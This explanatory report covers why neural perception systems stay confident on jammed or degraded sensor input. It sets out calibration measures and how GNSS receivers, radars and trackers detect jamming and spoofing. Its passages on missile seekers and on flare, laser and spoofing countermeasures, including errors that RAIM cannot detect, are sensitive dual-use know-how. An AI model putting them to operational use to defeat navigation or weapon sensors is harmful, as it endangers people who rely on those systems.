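# Confident errors of machine perception under jammed or degraded sensor input

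## Jammed sensors and what a model's confidence means

A machine perception system turns the output of a sensor, such as a camera, radar or microphone, into a statement about the world, such as "there is a tank at this spot". Neural networks, programs that learn such a task from labelled examples, now do much of this work, and they usually attach to each answer a number that looks like the probability that the answer is right. Jamming (deliberate interference that drowns out or corrupts a sensor's signal), fog, glare or a failing detector can remove nearly all the information the network needs. Some networks still identify objects and attach numbers as high as before, so the rest of the system can't tell from the number that anything is wrong. This fault matters most where a machine acts on the answer with no person in between, as a guided weapon may do.

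A missile seeker is the part of a guided missile that finds the target and steers towards it on the final approach. In a hypothetical case, a laser on the ground saturates the seeker's infrared detector as the missile closes on an armoured vehicle, and the image turns to noise. The network that processes the detector's images still outputs "tank, 97%", as it did a second earlier when the image showed a tank.

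The case is invented, but the number is plausible. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) reports that a network for reading handwritten digits had a mean confidence of 91% on pure random noise. Two networks for classifying small colour photographs had a mean confidence of 77%, even though one of them had 100 classes. Other networks are less confident on noise. *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) tested Inception-v4, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, on 100 images of random noise, and the highest-scoring class received only about 8% on average.

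Networks of this general kind already steer weapons. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reports that jamming is pushing Ukraine towards drones that people still fly by hand but whose neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch to the target. Russia also uses AI-powered drones, according to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026), and President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027. When jamming cuts a pilot's radio link, the drone relies more on its onboard camera and network, but smoke, glare or a laser can blind the camera too.

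### From sensor to decision

*The Application of Deep Learning Algorithms to Longwave Infrared Missile Seekers* (Westlake, 2021), a doctoral thesis funded by the missile maker MBDA, describes the whole chain for missiles aimed at ships. Heat radiation from the scene passes through a protective dome and an aperture, and a lens focuses it on an array of detector cells. Each cell produces a current proportional to the number of photons it absorbs, and the currents together form a thermal picture. Preprocessing software may then clean and rescale the picture.

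In older designs, a filter moves across the picture and marks patches that differ in brightness from their surroundings. A further step cuts out the object's outline, computes a few descriptors of its shape and brightness, and passes them to a classifier that names the type of ship. A newer network can find and name the ship in one pass. Finally, the system selects one of several ships to attack and a point on it to aim for. All this happens in milliseconds, without an operator. Radar recognition follows a similar order. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of recognition in pictures built from radar echoes, divides the task into detection and classification and lists stable performance under electronic jamming among the requirements.

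Each stage in the chain passes on its result, but it passes on no information about the condition of its input unless an engineer adds a channel for it. Conventional receivers and trackers often have such a channel, an alarm that signals loss of lock, meaning they can no longer follow their signal or target. Preprocessing can also remove the evidence that an input was degraded, since a step that stretches every frame to the same range of brightness will turn an almost empty frame into a high-contrast one.

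### What can happen to the input

The sensor data may simply lose information, and engineers call the result degraded input. Noise jamming causes this loss deliberately, but weather can also cause it. Fog droplets scatter infrared light, as Westlake explains, while rain can cut its transmission by as much as 20% per kilometre and also coats every surface with water, which evens out the temperature differences that make a ship stand out. Dropout, where part of the sensor stops delivering data, also degrades the input.

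In deception, the enemy instead supplies a false signal built to look genuine, which is called spoofing in satellite navigation. Ships under attack from infrared missiles launch flares that burn for 30 to 60 seconds and look about as large as the ship. The crew can fire them at increasing distances to lead the seeker from one flare to the next until the ship is outside its field of view. The seeker has a strong, clean signal throughout. Defenders also combine flares with lasers that dazzle the detector. According to Westlake, the lasers achieve little alone, but together with flares they raise the chance of defeating a missile to 85%.

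The sensor may also work perfectly but show something real that was not in the training data. This is unfamiliar input, which researchers call "out-of-distribution". Navies operate about 2,300 classes of vessel and commission new ones every year, so a seeker will eventually encounter a ship unlike any in its training data. *Cautious Deep Learning* gives an everyday example. Its test network had no class for boxing and labeled a photograph of Muhammad Ali standing over Sonny Liston "volleyball", with 38% confidence.

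What follows is mainly about lost information, but this problem can overlap with unfamiliar input. A frame of pure noise has lost its information and is also unlike anything in a normal training set, so methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs have some chance of catching it.

### Confidence and calibration

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. If the scores are 4 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for car, the powers are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and their sum is 58.3. After rounding, tank gets 94%, truck 5% and car 2%.

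The function's output depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of −6, −9 and −10 would also give tank 94%. The function assigns no probability to "none of these". *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), calls the underlying premise the closed set assumption: a model trained on cats and dogs works as if the world contained nothing else.

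The highest of these numbers is the model's confidence in its answer. A model that produces text can also state its confidence in words. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces a test in which researchers showed the AI model Claude increasingly blurred versions of a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto and asked where it was. The answer changed from the right bridge to "Kyoto, Japan" and then to Lake Como in Italy, while the stated confidence stayed between 60% and 90%.

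Whether such a number deserves belief is a question of calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of all the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. A single answer cannot be calibrated or uncalibrated; one needs a whole set of them. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, for which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) is a standard reference. An analyst sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin weight according to the number of answers in it:

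ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of bin − mean confidence of bin|

The expected calibration error is an average, so it can hide a failure like the seeker's. Suppose a classifier with four classes is given 1,000 pictures, 960 of them clear and 40 ruined by jamming, and reports 95% confidence in every answer. It gets 912 of the clear pictures right, which is 95%. On the ruined ones it can only guess, and it gets 10 right. Its overall accuracy is 92.2% and its expected calibration error is 2.8 percentage points, which looks excellent. On the ruined pictures alone, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 70 points. The calculation groups answers by confidence and ignores the state of the sensor, so all 1,000 answers fall into the same bin, where the clear pictures far outnumber the ruined ones. A stricter variant, the maximum calibration error, uses the worst bin instead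 of the average, but here it would also be 2.8 points because there is only one bin.

Good calibration in ordinary conditions is weak evidence that a model will be well calibrated when its sensors are jammed. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) showed that some newer families of networks are both highly accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. But when Valdenegro-Toro compared methods of estimating uncertainty on test pictures corrupted at five levels of severity, every method's calibration error grew as the corruption got worse.

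*Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025) tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, under rising noise. Word errors climbed quickly once the noise was stronger than the speech. Calibration deteriorated sharply only later, when the noise had roughly three to ten times the power of the speech. In severe noise, even words with confidence scores between 0.7 and 1.0 were increasingly likely to be wrong. The expected calibration error alone did not reveal this.

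Calibration also depends on the type of network. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared the calibration error of detectors for self-driving cars, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (the worst possible). The error of the fast YOLO detectors stayed low in all weathers. For Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, it rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain. DETR, which uses the transformer design that also underlies language models, had an error of 0.44 in clear weather and 0.58 at night, so most of its error was already present in clear weather. The measure gives only the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so these figures don't show whether DETR's confidence was too high or too low.

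Correcting a model's confidence scores does not improve its perception. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test on artificially fogged street scenes in which a score correction improved calibration, but fog still degraded the detector's ability to locate objects. Even perfectly calibrated confidence can be useless as an alarm, because an alarm has to separate good answers from bad ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every answer has no calibration error, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong.

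### Alarms, abstention and the safe state

A detector can report a target that is not there (a false detection) or fail to report one that is (a missed target). Westlake recalls that during the Falklands War a British Sea Skua missile failed to recognise the patrol boat *Alférez Sobral* and flew harmlessly over it. Fog seems to produce mainly misses. In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026), heavier fog made a drone detector miss many more drones but caused few confident false detections. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) likewise found that fog lowered confidence, and that from about the fourth severity level the standard detector made no confident correct detections. A false detection, such as a seeker reporting a tank in noise, is therefore only one possible failure, and for a system looking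 for incoming drones a missed target may be more dangerous.

A perception system's warnings can fail in two ways: a false alarm flags a correct output, and a missed alarm leaves a wrong output unflagged. A missed alarm produces a silent error, which the rest of the system will use as if it were correct. Any alarm that compares a score with a threshold trades one kind of failure against the other, and the right threshold for clear weather may not suit fog. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* notes that when engineers tune detector thresholds on data like the training data, those thresholds don't guarantee any particular rate of missed targets once conditions shift.

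Even when a model is highly confident on noise, its confidence may still be usable as an alarm. In the 2016 experiments, one photograph classifier had a mean confidence of 77% on noise, but it still gave a real photograph a higher score than a noise image in about 97 of 100 random pairings. For the classifier with 100 classes, the figure was 88. A well-placed threshold would have caught much of the noise, but someone would have had to know where to set it.

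A model can also decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, that ordinary models always make a prediction, even a probably wrong one, unless a designer adds a reject option. A model with this option may reject an input because it is ambiguous between known classes or unlike the training data. Both kinds of rejection involve a trade-off between avoiding errors and answering more inputs. For ambiguous inputs, *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes two options. The designer can fix the share of inputs that the model must answer and minimize errors among them, or fix the tolerable error and have the model answer as many inputs as that allows.

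*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that answer questions about pictures, using pictures that were relevant, unrelated, blank or pure noise. The models answered without relevant visual evidence at rates of 57% to 75%. The wording of an answer is little help in detecting this, since according to *MIRAGE* (2026), descriptions of absent images show no noticeable difference from descriptions of real ones. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), training stopped a model from answering when the image was blank, but the model still accepted some wrong images of the right kind and began to decline some valid ones.

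A warning is useful only if the system can do something better in response. Safety engineers use the term "safe state" for the condition a system enters when it detects a fault, to minimize harm. CCAM Taxonomy's *Safe state* (2025), a glossary entry for automated driving that draws on the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, defines it as an operating mode "without an unreasonable level of risk". A car can slow down and stop at the roadside, but a missile in flight cannot stop, and turning away, destroying itself or flying on each puts somebody at risk.

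There is disagreement about whether a warning should come from the network's own confidence or from a separate monitor, a component that judges whether the perception output may be used. There is also disagreement about what a weapon should do when the warning arrives. Some would have it break off whenever its perception is in doubt, while others would train it to keep working through the interference. Both approaches lead to errors. The radar network in *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) still identified the target correctly about 76% of the time when noise and jamming were each ten times as strong as the signal. Under those conditions, a weapon that broke off at every sign of jamming would discard many correct identifications, and one that carried on would be wrong about one time in four.

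## How conventional receivers, radars and trackers report a lost signal

Satellite navigation receivers, radars and older image trackers search for signals whose form their designers knew in advance, so they can measure how well the incoming data fit that form and raise an alarm when the fit is poor. Anyone who wants a comparable warning from a neural network needs to know what these alarms measure and when they do not go off.

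### Inside a satellite navigation receiver

Navigation satellites, such as those of the American GPS and the European Galileo, orbit about 20,000 km above the Earth, and their signals reach the ground weaker than the receiver's background noise. A receiver can still find them because each satellite repeats a known code, of which the receiver holds a copy. Borio, Dovis and colleagues (2016), in *Impact and Detection of GNSS Jammers on Consumer Grade Satellite Navigation Receivers*, describe the digitised input as a sum:

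y = s + v·q + w

Here s is the satellite signals, w is random noise, q is the jamming signal and v is the jamming signal's strength, which is zero in normal conditions. Each stage of the receiver processes this sum differently, so each provides different evidence of jamming.

The first indicator of jamming in a satellite navigation receiver is the amplifier's automatic gain control, which adjusts the amplification so that the input fills the range of the analog-to-digital converter. The satellite signals add almost nothing to the total power, so the gain normally stays nearly constant, but a strong jammer lowers it. Borio and colleagues tested a consumer receiver in a shielded chamber, next to a jammer of the kind that plugs into a car's cigarette lighter. The gain reading dropped markedly as the jamming power rose over about 20 minutes. An alarm can go off when the reading stays below a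 threshold for a set time, which is 0.02 seconds in one design. But three units of the same model gave slightly different readings under the same interference, so engineers generally have to find the threshold by trial.

The numbers that leave the converter allow another check. Without jamming, they follow the bell curve of Gaussian noise. Most civilian jammers send a tone that sweeps rapidly through the frequency band, and this distorts the curve. A chi-squared test measures the distortion by sorting the numbers into bins and comparing the count in each bin with the expected count:

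D = Σ (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

Jamming with Gaussian noise does not change the shape of the curve, so this test does not detect it, but the gain control still registers the extra power.

To find a satellite, the receiver compares the input with its copy of the code at many possible delays and frequencies, a search called acquisition. The right combination produces a single tall peak. Interference narrows the gap between that peak and the background, which makes even a conventional receiver more likely to detect a satellite that isn't there or to measure the wrong delay for one that is.

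Once the receiver follows a satellite, it keeps estimating the carrier-to-noise ratio, which is the power of the signal divided by the noise power in one hertz of bandwidth. Engineers state it in decibels (dB), a scale on which every 10 dB is a factor of ten. Jamming adds to the noise:

effective ratio = C ÷ (N₀ + κJ)

C is the signal power, N₀ is the noise power per hertz, J is the jamming power, and κ measures how much of the jamming remains after the receiver compares the incoming signal with the code. If the jammer adds nine times the ordinary noise, the denominator grows tenfold and a normal ratio of 45 dB-Hz drops to 35 dB-Hz. In the chamber experiment, the average ratio fell by about 15 dB at full jamming power. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (Kriezis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives 27 dB-Hz as the minimum at which an aviation receiver should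 use a signal.

The ratio falls both when a building or tree weakens C and when a jammer raises the denominator. For this reason, alarms based on a single satellite's ratio work well for a stationary receiver but poorly for a moving one, as Borio and colleagues note. Comparing satellites helps, since an obstacle usually weakens some signals more than others, while jamming lowers all the ratios together.

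The receiver follows each signal with tracking loops, which continually measure the mismatch between the input and the receiver's own copy of the code and carrier wave, and adjust the copy to drive the mismatch towards zero. Engineers commonly set the limit for keeping lock at three standard deviations of the normal mismatch. In an example from Borio and colleagues, interference pushed the carrier loop beyond this limit but affected the code loop less.

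A lock detector condenses the state of the carrier loop into one number. A common design splits the received signal into a part I that is in step with the local carrier and a part Q that is a quarter of a cycle out of step, then computes

L = (I² − Q²) ÷ (I² + Q²)

For a clean signal with a phase error φ, the lock indicator L equals cos 2φ, so it is 1 when the phases match and 0 when they differ by 45°. Pure noise divides its power equally between the in-phase (I) and quadrature (Q) components, so L again averages about 0. If L stays below a threshold for long enough, the receiver declares loss of lock and stops using that satellite. With fewer than four satellites left, it can no longer compute a full position.

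### Checking the satellites against one another

A receiver can keep lock on every satellite and still measure its distance to some of them wrongly. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) looks for such errors by checking the measured distances against one another. RAIM is a form of integrity monitoring, which warns the user when an output may be wrong by more than an allowed amount.

The receiver solves for four unknowns: its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. Four satellites are just enough to find them but leave no extra measurement to check the answer. With six satellites, the receiver computes the position and clock error that best fit all six measured distances. The residuals are the differences between the measured distances and those the solution implies. Six measurements minus four unknowns leave two degrees of freedom, so the residuals can vary in only two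 independent ways.

Next, the receiver divides each residual by the usual range error, squares the results and adds them up. If the range errors are independent, Gaussian and of the expected size, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the probability that it exceeds a value T is e^(−T/2). To allow one false alarm in 1,000 checks, the designer sets this probability to 0.001:

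T = 2 × ln 1,000 = 13.8

If the usual range error is 5 m, the alarm goes off when the square root of the summed squared residuals exceeds 5 × √13.8 = 18.6 m.

An error in one satellite's measurement shows up only partly in the residuals, because the computed position shifts to absorb the rest. With six satellites and four unknowns, a third of a single satellite's squared error remains in the residuals on average. For a satellite with this average share, an error must reach about 32 m to trigger the alarm without any contribution from ordinary noise. A larger error can go undetected if the satellites are unfavourably arranged.

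Moderate jamming may make every measurement noisier. If it doubles the range errors to 10 m, the sum of squares grows fourfold on average, but a single check has only an 18% chance of raising the alarm. At 20 m the chance is 65%. The receiver repeats the check, so it will probably raise the alarm eventually, but it can give the user a wrong position first.

Errors that agree with one another are a worse problem. Suppose all six distances change by exactly the amounts by which they would change if the receiver had moved 500 m east. The best fit is then a position 500 m too far east, and the residuals are as small as before. In matrix form, the residuals are

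r = (I − H(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ)e

where I is the identity matrix, e holds the range errors, and H describes how each distance responds to the four unknowns. Any set of errors that has the form Hb, for some false shift b, makes r zero. Adding 300 m to every distance is another such set, but that shifts only the clock, by one microsecond, and leaves the position correct. Spoofing equipment that simulates all the satellites for one false location produces errors of the form Hb as a matter of course. RAIM can detect satellites that disagree, but agreement does not prove that the signals are genuine.

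### How a radar avoids false targets

A radar divides the space it searches into cells and tests each one for an echo. If it used a fixed detection threshold, jamming would raise the noise above that threshold in many cells and fill the screen with false targets. Constant-false-alarm-rate detection prevents this by setting the threshold according to the noise around the tested cell. The radar averages the power in nearby cells, excluding the immediate neighbours because they may contain part of the same echo, and multiplies that average by a fixed factor to get the threshold.

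The factor depends on the number of reference cells N and the false-alarm probability P that the designer allows. For ordinary receiver noise, whose power follows an exponential distribution, it is

α = N × (P^(−1/N) − 1)

With 16 reference cells and a false-alarm probability of one in a million, α is 21.9, so an echo counts as a target only if its power is at least 21.9 times the average noise power. If the noise level were known exactly, a factor of 13.8 would be enough. The larger factor compensates for the error in estimating the noise from only 16 cells.

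Jamming that spreads evenly over the cells raises the tested cell and the threshold by the same proportion. The false-alarm probability stays at one in a million, while real targets disappear below the threshold. For a target whose echo strength varies randomly from one scan to the next, which radar engineers call a Swerling 1 target, the probability of detection is

P_D = (1 + α ÷ (N × (1 + S)))^(−N)

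where S is the ratio of signal to noise. At 20 dB, or S = 100, the radar detects the target about 81% of the time. If jamming cuts the ratio to 10 dB, detection falls to 15%, and at 0 dB, where signal and noise are equally strong, to about 0.02%. The radar goes blind instead of inventing targets.

A radar screen without targets looks the same whether the sky is empty or the radar is jammed. But the radar already measures the noise level to set its detection threshold, and a sudden rise in that level can warn the operator.

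The guarantee also holds only if the noise is even across the cells. If jamming raises the noise a hundredfold in the tested cell and in eight of the reference cells, but leaves the other eight quiet, the average underestimates the noise in the tested cell, and the false-alarm probability rises from one in a million to about nine in 10,000. A deceptive jammer can also create false targets by sending back copies of the radar's own pulse. Each copy is a strong echo surrounded by quiet cells, so it passes the test as a genuine target would.

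The same reasoning can set the alarm threshold of a navigation receiver if the designer has a probability model for conditions without jamming. Borio and colleagues warn that such a model is hard to obtain because the number of satellites, the surroundings and the signal strength all vary. Kriezis and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by using total received power instead of the carrier-to-noise ratio. They recorded ten days without interference at Stanford University, fitted a deliberately wide Gaussian curve to the data and allowed one false alarm per million seconds, or about one every 12 days. The resulting threshold was 1.92 dB (56%) above normal power.

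They then tested it at Jammertest, an annual exercise on the Norwegian island of Andøya in which the authorities jam and spoof satellite navigation. In the 2024 exercise, the alarm recognised the presence or absence of interference with more than 99% accuracy, with no tuning on data from the site beyond an automatic calibration. In periods without interference it was active for up to 0.8% of the time, far more than the design figure, mainly because the receivers took time to respond when jamming started or stopped. The receivers were stationary and used calibrated equipment, so conditions were more stable than they would be in a missile or a drone.

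### How a tracker notices that it has lost the target

A tracker follows a target through a series of measurements. Its tracking filter, usually some version of the Kalman filter, predicts where the target will be next and how uncertain that prediction is. When the next measurement arrives, the filter compares it with the prediction:

d² = νᵀS⁻¹ν

Here ν is the difference between measurement and prediction, and S is a matrix that combines the uncertainties of both. A measurement whose d² is too large falls outside the gate, the region in which the filter accepts measurements.

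For example, suppose a target is on flat ground, with a prediction error of 3 m and a measurement error of 4 m along each axis. The errors combine to 5 m (√(3² + 4²)), so d² is the squared distance between measurement and prediction divided by 25. A threshold of 9.2 rejects one genuine measurement in 100 and sets the gate's radius at about 15 m. A measurement 12 m from the prediction has a d² of 5.8 and is accepted, while one 20 m away has a d² of 16 and is rejected. After several frames in a row without an acceptable measurement, the tracker reports that it has lost the target.

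During such a gap the prediction becomes less certain, so the gate widens. If the prediction error has grown from 3 m to 12 m, the measurement at 20 m has a d² of only 2.5 and passes. Just after jamming, a tracker can therefore accept a wrong target that it would have rejected a few seconds earlier. A deceptive signal can also lead the tracker away without a gap, by starting at the target's position and moving off slowly enough to stay inside the gate while the prediction follows it. Flares that lure a missile seeker away from a ship step by step exploit the same weakness.

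Correlation trackers, which follow an object in a video image, use another test. They pass a filter over each frame, and the filter's response should have a sharp peak at the object and stay close to zero elsewhere. The response always has a highest point somewhere, even when the frame contains only noise, so its position alone is no evidence that the object is there. The tracker also has to check how far the peak stands out:

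peak-to-sidelobe ratio = (peak − mean of sidelobe) ÷ standard deviation of sidelobe

*Visual Object Tracking Using Adaptive Correlation Filters* (David Bolme and colleagues, 2010) used the peak-to-sidelobe ratio, which compares the peak of the response with the sidelobe, the response outside an 11-by-11-pixel window around the peak. In the paper's tests, the ratio was between 20 and 60 during normal tracking, and a drop to around 7 indicated that something had covered the object or that tracking had failed. The tracker could then pause, so that it did not learn the appearance of the obstacle, and resume when the object came back into view.

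Pure noise should fall well below that level. A noise frame of 64 by 64 pixels has about 4,000 values. If they are independent and Gaussian, the largest is typically three to four standard deviations above the mean, so the ratio would be about 3 or 4. But the test measures only how distinct the peak is, and a second vehicle of the same type or a good decoy can produce a sharp peak in the wrong place.

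### Wrong positions without an alarm

Strong jamming is easier for all this equipment to handle, because when the signal disappears altogether, a well-designed system can warn its user or switch to a backup. Borio and colleagues regard intermediate jamming power as the most dangerous, because it can degrade a receiver's performance considerably without making it lose lock.

A sea trial off Flamborough Head on the English east coast demonstrated both situations in April 2008. Grant, Williams and colleagues (2009) report in *GPS Jamming and the Impact on Maritime Navigation* that the lighthouse authorities of the United Kingdom and Ireland sent their vessel *Pole Star* back and forth through the beam of a jammer of about 1.5 watts. As the ship entered the jammed area, alarms sounded on the bridge over about ten minutes. They came from the GPS receivers, the system that broadcasts the ship's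 position to other vessels, the dynamic positioning system, the gyrocompass calibration and the emergency radio. The crew had expected the alarms and could silence them one by one. An unprepared crew, perhaps a single officer at night, might have been distracted by so many at once.

Three additional receivers on board recorded their output throughout the trial. A receiver's own software marks each position it transmits as valid or invalid with a one-bit flag. Grant and colleagues kept only the positions flagged as valid, but two typical marine receivers still gave wrong positions as the ship entered and left the jammed area. Some errors were small, and others were tens of kilometres. One position was inland, 22 km west of the ship. The team could measure this error because the ship also carried a receiver for eLoran, a land-based radio navigation system that GPS jamming does not affect.

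Most of the wrong positions came with reported speeds above 100 knots, and the highest was more than 5,000 knots, while the ship steamed at about 10. Comparing each position with the previous one, as a tracking filter does, would have exposed these errors. The third receiver, a more expensive surveying model, stopped its output under interference and reported no wrong positions. This suggests that the marine receivers failed to flag at least the most obvious errors because of their design rather than any physical limit.

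Better plausibility checks would still miss some false positions. *Availability and Safety*, by Grant, Williams and colleagues, describes a later demonstration on another ship, the *Galatea*, in which the jamming power rose slowly. This time the receivers gave not only absurd positions but also ones that wandered gradually and differed only slightly from the true position. A navigator could easily have believed these less obvious errors, and they would have passed a test against the ship's possible speed.

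The length of the dangerous phase depends on the receiver. *GNSS Jamming Resilience for Close to Shore Navigation in the Northern Sea* (Glomsvoll and Bonenberg, 2016) describes a Norwegian trial in which a small boat slowly carried a jammer towards a drifting ship with three receivers. The ship's own Furuno receiver began to give seriously misleading positions when the jammer was 1,600 m away. A Leica surveying receiver and a cheap Garmin handheld stayed accurate to within a few metres until the jammer was 800 m away. At that point the Leica stopped its output, while the Garmin gave wrong positions until the jammer was 100 m away.

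Even the same receiver can react differently to the same jamming. *Evaluating GNSS Receiver Resilience* (2025), a laboratory comparison of three low-cost receivers, repeated every jamming test 50 times with identical simulated satellite signals. Under weak frequency-modulated jamming, an older receiver hardly reacted for the first 50 seconds, but then its position drifted by more than 2 m in many runs and by up to 4 m in some. A newer receiver withstood a single-frequency jammer a hundred times as strong as the older one could. Errors of a few metres matter little on the open sea, but because identical runs gave different results, a single successful test is weak evidence of how a receiver will behave near its limit.

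A receiver that keeps reporting positions under jamming need not mislead its users if it also reports how uncertain those positions are. *Jammertest 2022* (2023) describes a low-cost receiver whose position error grew to hundreds of metres. The receiver's own estimate of the possible error also grew, and it consistently covered the actual error. An application that reads only the position would miss this warning. Expensive surveying receivers in the same exercise stopped reporting positions instead, some of them once the carrier-to-noise ratio fell to 36 dB-Hz. This avoided misleading positions, but it also withheld rough ones that might have been useful.

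Measurements near a war zone confirm that real jamming can fall into this middle range. *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (RNTF, 2026) gives results from jamming that Islam, Hammarberg and colleagues at the Finnish Geospatial Research Institute recorded in eastern Estonia. The receiver never lost tracking completely, but its carrier-to-noise ratios, tracking loops and position accuracy all deteriorated. Galileo's message authentication, a cryptographic check intended to expose spoofing, also failed for some satellites, although nobody was sending false signals. A system that treats every failed authentication as spoofing would misclassify this kind of jamming.

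### When the false signal looks right

Spoofing is harder to notice than jamming because the false signal imitates a real one. Signal strength often reveals it, since the false signal has to overpower the real one. Android Developers' *Detect GNSS jamming and spoofing* explains that spoofing raises the carrier-to-noise ratio, whereas jamming lowers it. But Kriezis and colleagues point out that an attacker can add noise to the false signals to keep the ratio at its normal level.

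In their own test, identifying spoofing was much harder than noticing interference. On the spoofing day of Jammertest 2024, the transmitters rebroadcast real satellite signals from another place. The alarm for any kind of interference still worked more than 99% of the time. But when the system used the especially steady signal of a satellite that broadcasts navigation corrections, it labelled the interference as spoofing only 53% to 67% of the time. When it used ordinary GPS satellites, it almost never did so and reported jamming instead. This was partly because the receiver did not track the false signals at all in two of the seven tests. The general alarm would have been enough for a system that only needs to detect when its position may be unreliable.

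Many consumer devices don't act on even that evidence. During the 2022 exercise, false signals quickly fooled the participants' phones. One participant's fitness app recorded a six-kilometre run in six minutes, with more than 450 m of climbing, and accepted it as a personal best. *Jammertest 2022* infers that the phone did not compare the satellite position with its motion sensors and that the app did not filter out impossible performances. Yet even cheap receivers that monitored the power in their frequency band registered an obvious change when the false signals were too weak to affect the positions they calculated.

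A slow attack gives less evidence at any one moment. TechSpot's *Norway spent 40 minutes convincing a helicopter's GPS it was flying into* (2026) describes a 2024 demonstration in which engineers raised the power of a spoofing signal over about 40 minutes, until the map showed the test site in the Norwegian Sea. An alarm triggered only by sudden changes could miss this increase, whereas one that compares the power with a fixed normal level would be more likely to detect it. ESA's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest* quotes Lars Amdal, an air ambulance pilot who considers spoofing worse than jamming. Jamming makes the aircraft's systems go black, but when spoofing moves the displayed position, "we cannot know if it is really us moving or the signal".

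Simple receivers were still easy to fool at the exercise in September 2026, according to ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* (2026). But in the same week, receivers computed their position for the first time from Galileo's new encrypted signals, which five satellites transmitted for two hours. The new service adds something to the signal that an attacker cannot easily imitate, which should allow receivers to detect and reject many spoofing attacks.

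### Why the designer could build an alarm

These alarms are possible because the designer had an explicit model of signal and noise. The RAIM threshold of 13.8 follows from the assumption that range errors are independent, Gaussian and of a known size. The radar's factor of 21.9 follows from the distribution of noise power. Such a model describes the data a healthy system should produce, so the designer can calculate how often that system will exceed a given threshold by chance.

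The model also determines what an alarm will miss. A consistent set of spoofed distances satisfies every assumption behind RAIM, and moderate jamming can stay within the variation that the designer allowed for. By contrast, a model of how a ship moves would have been enough to reject the wildest positions on the *Pole Star*, but the receivers marked them as valid.

A system that learns from examples can still have an alarm of this kind. The correlation tracker learns its filter from images of the object, but its designer also specifies the response it should produce, a sharp peak on a nearly flat background, and can measure any departure from it. An ordinary neural classifier learns which label belongs to which example, usually without a separate description of what a usable input looks like. Its designer therefore has no ready-made quantity to compare with a threshold, and must either construct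 one or use the sensor's own alarms to decide whether to accept the network's answer.

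## Why a neural network can stay confident on a ruined input

Ordinary training controls a classifier's confidence only on inputs like the training data. On a ruined input, confidence can be high or low for reasons that have little to do with how much signal is left, so a designer who has no other alarm cannot rely on it. Some of these reasons come from the network's arithmetic, others from the preprocessing or from what the network learned to recognise.

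### No place for "nothing there"

The softmax function divides 100% among the network's classes, even when a frame contains no usable signal. The least confident output a four-class network can give is 25% for each class, which requires all four raw scores to be equal. Because the function is exponential, small differences between scores can produce large differences between percentages. If one class scores 1 higher than the other three, which are tied, it receives 48%. A lead of 3 gives it 87%, and a lead of 5 gives it 98%.

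*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* reports that networks rarely divide their confidence evenly among the classes when an input is unfamiliar. Its 100-class classifier had a mean confidence of 56% on photographs of unfamiliar scenes but 77% on pure noise, so confidence did not fall along with the information in the picture.

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, describe an early fix that gives softmax a "none of these" option, one more output with a fixed score α:

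confidence in class c = e^(score of c) ÷ (e^α + Σ e^(score of each known class))

With α = 0 and the earlier scores of 4, 1 and 0 for tank, truck and car, tank's share drops only from 94% to 92%. With scores of −6, −9 and −10, it drops from 94% to 0.2%, and the extra output gets 99.7%. The fix works only if the scores are low when the target is missing, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure this, since every training picture shows one of the known classes.

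Many object detectors do learn such an option, a background class for patches of a picture that contain no object of interest. But possible backgrounds vary endlessly, and a training set contains few of them. Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and then showed it characters from the Devanagari script, which is used for Hindi. The network gave most of the characters a high score as one of the digits. When the researchers added Latin letters to the training data as background examples, the network assigned most Devanagari characters to the background class but still gave some a high probability of being a digit. A fogged patch of sky resembles ordinary sky, which may be why fog mostly made drone detectors miss their targets. A frame full of jamming noise may not resemble any of the background examples used in training.

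Models that answer in words are not limited to a list of classes and could simply write that the picture is unusable. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* traces their failure to do so to the training data, in which every question comes with a valid picture. No training example rewards or penalises any response to a missing one. The paper's theory assumes that the model fills the gap by averaging over the pictures that usually accompany such a question:

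p(answer | question, no picture) = ∫ p(answer | question, picture) × p̂(picture | question) d(picture)

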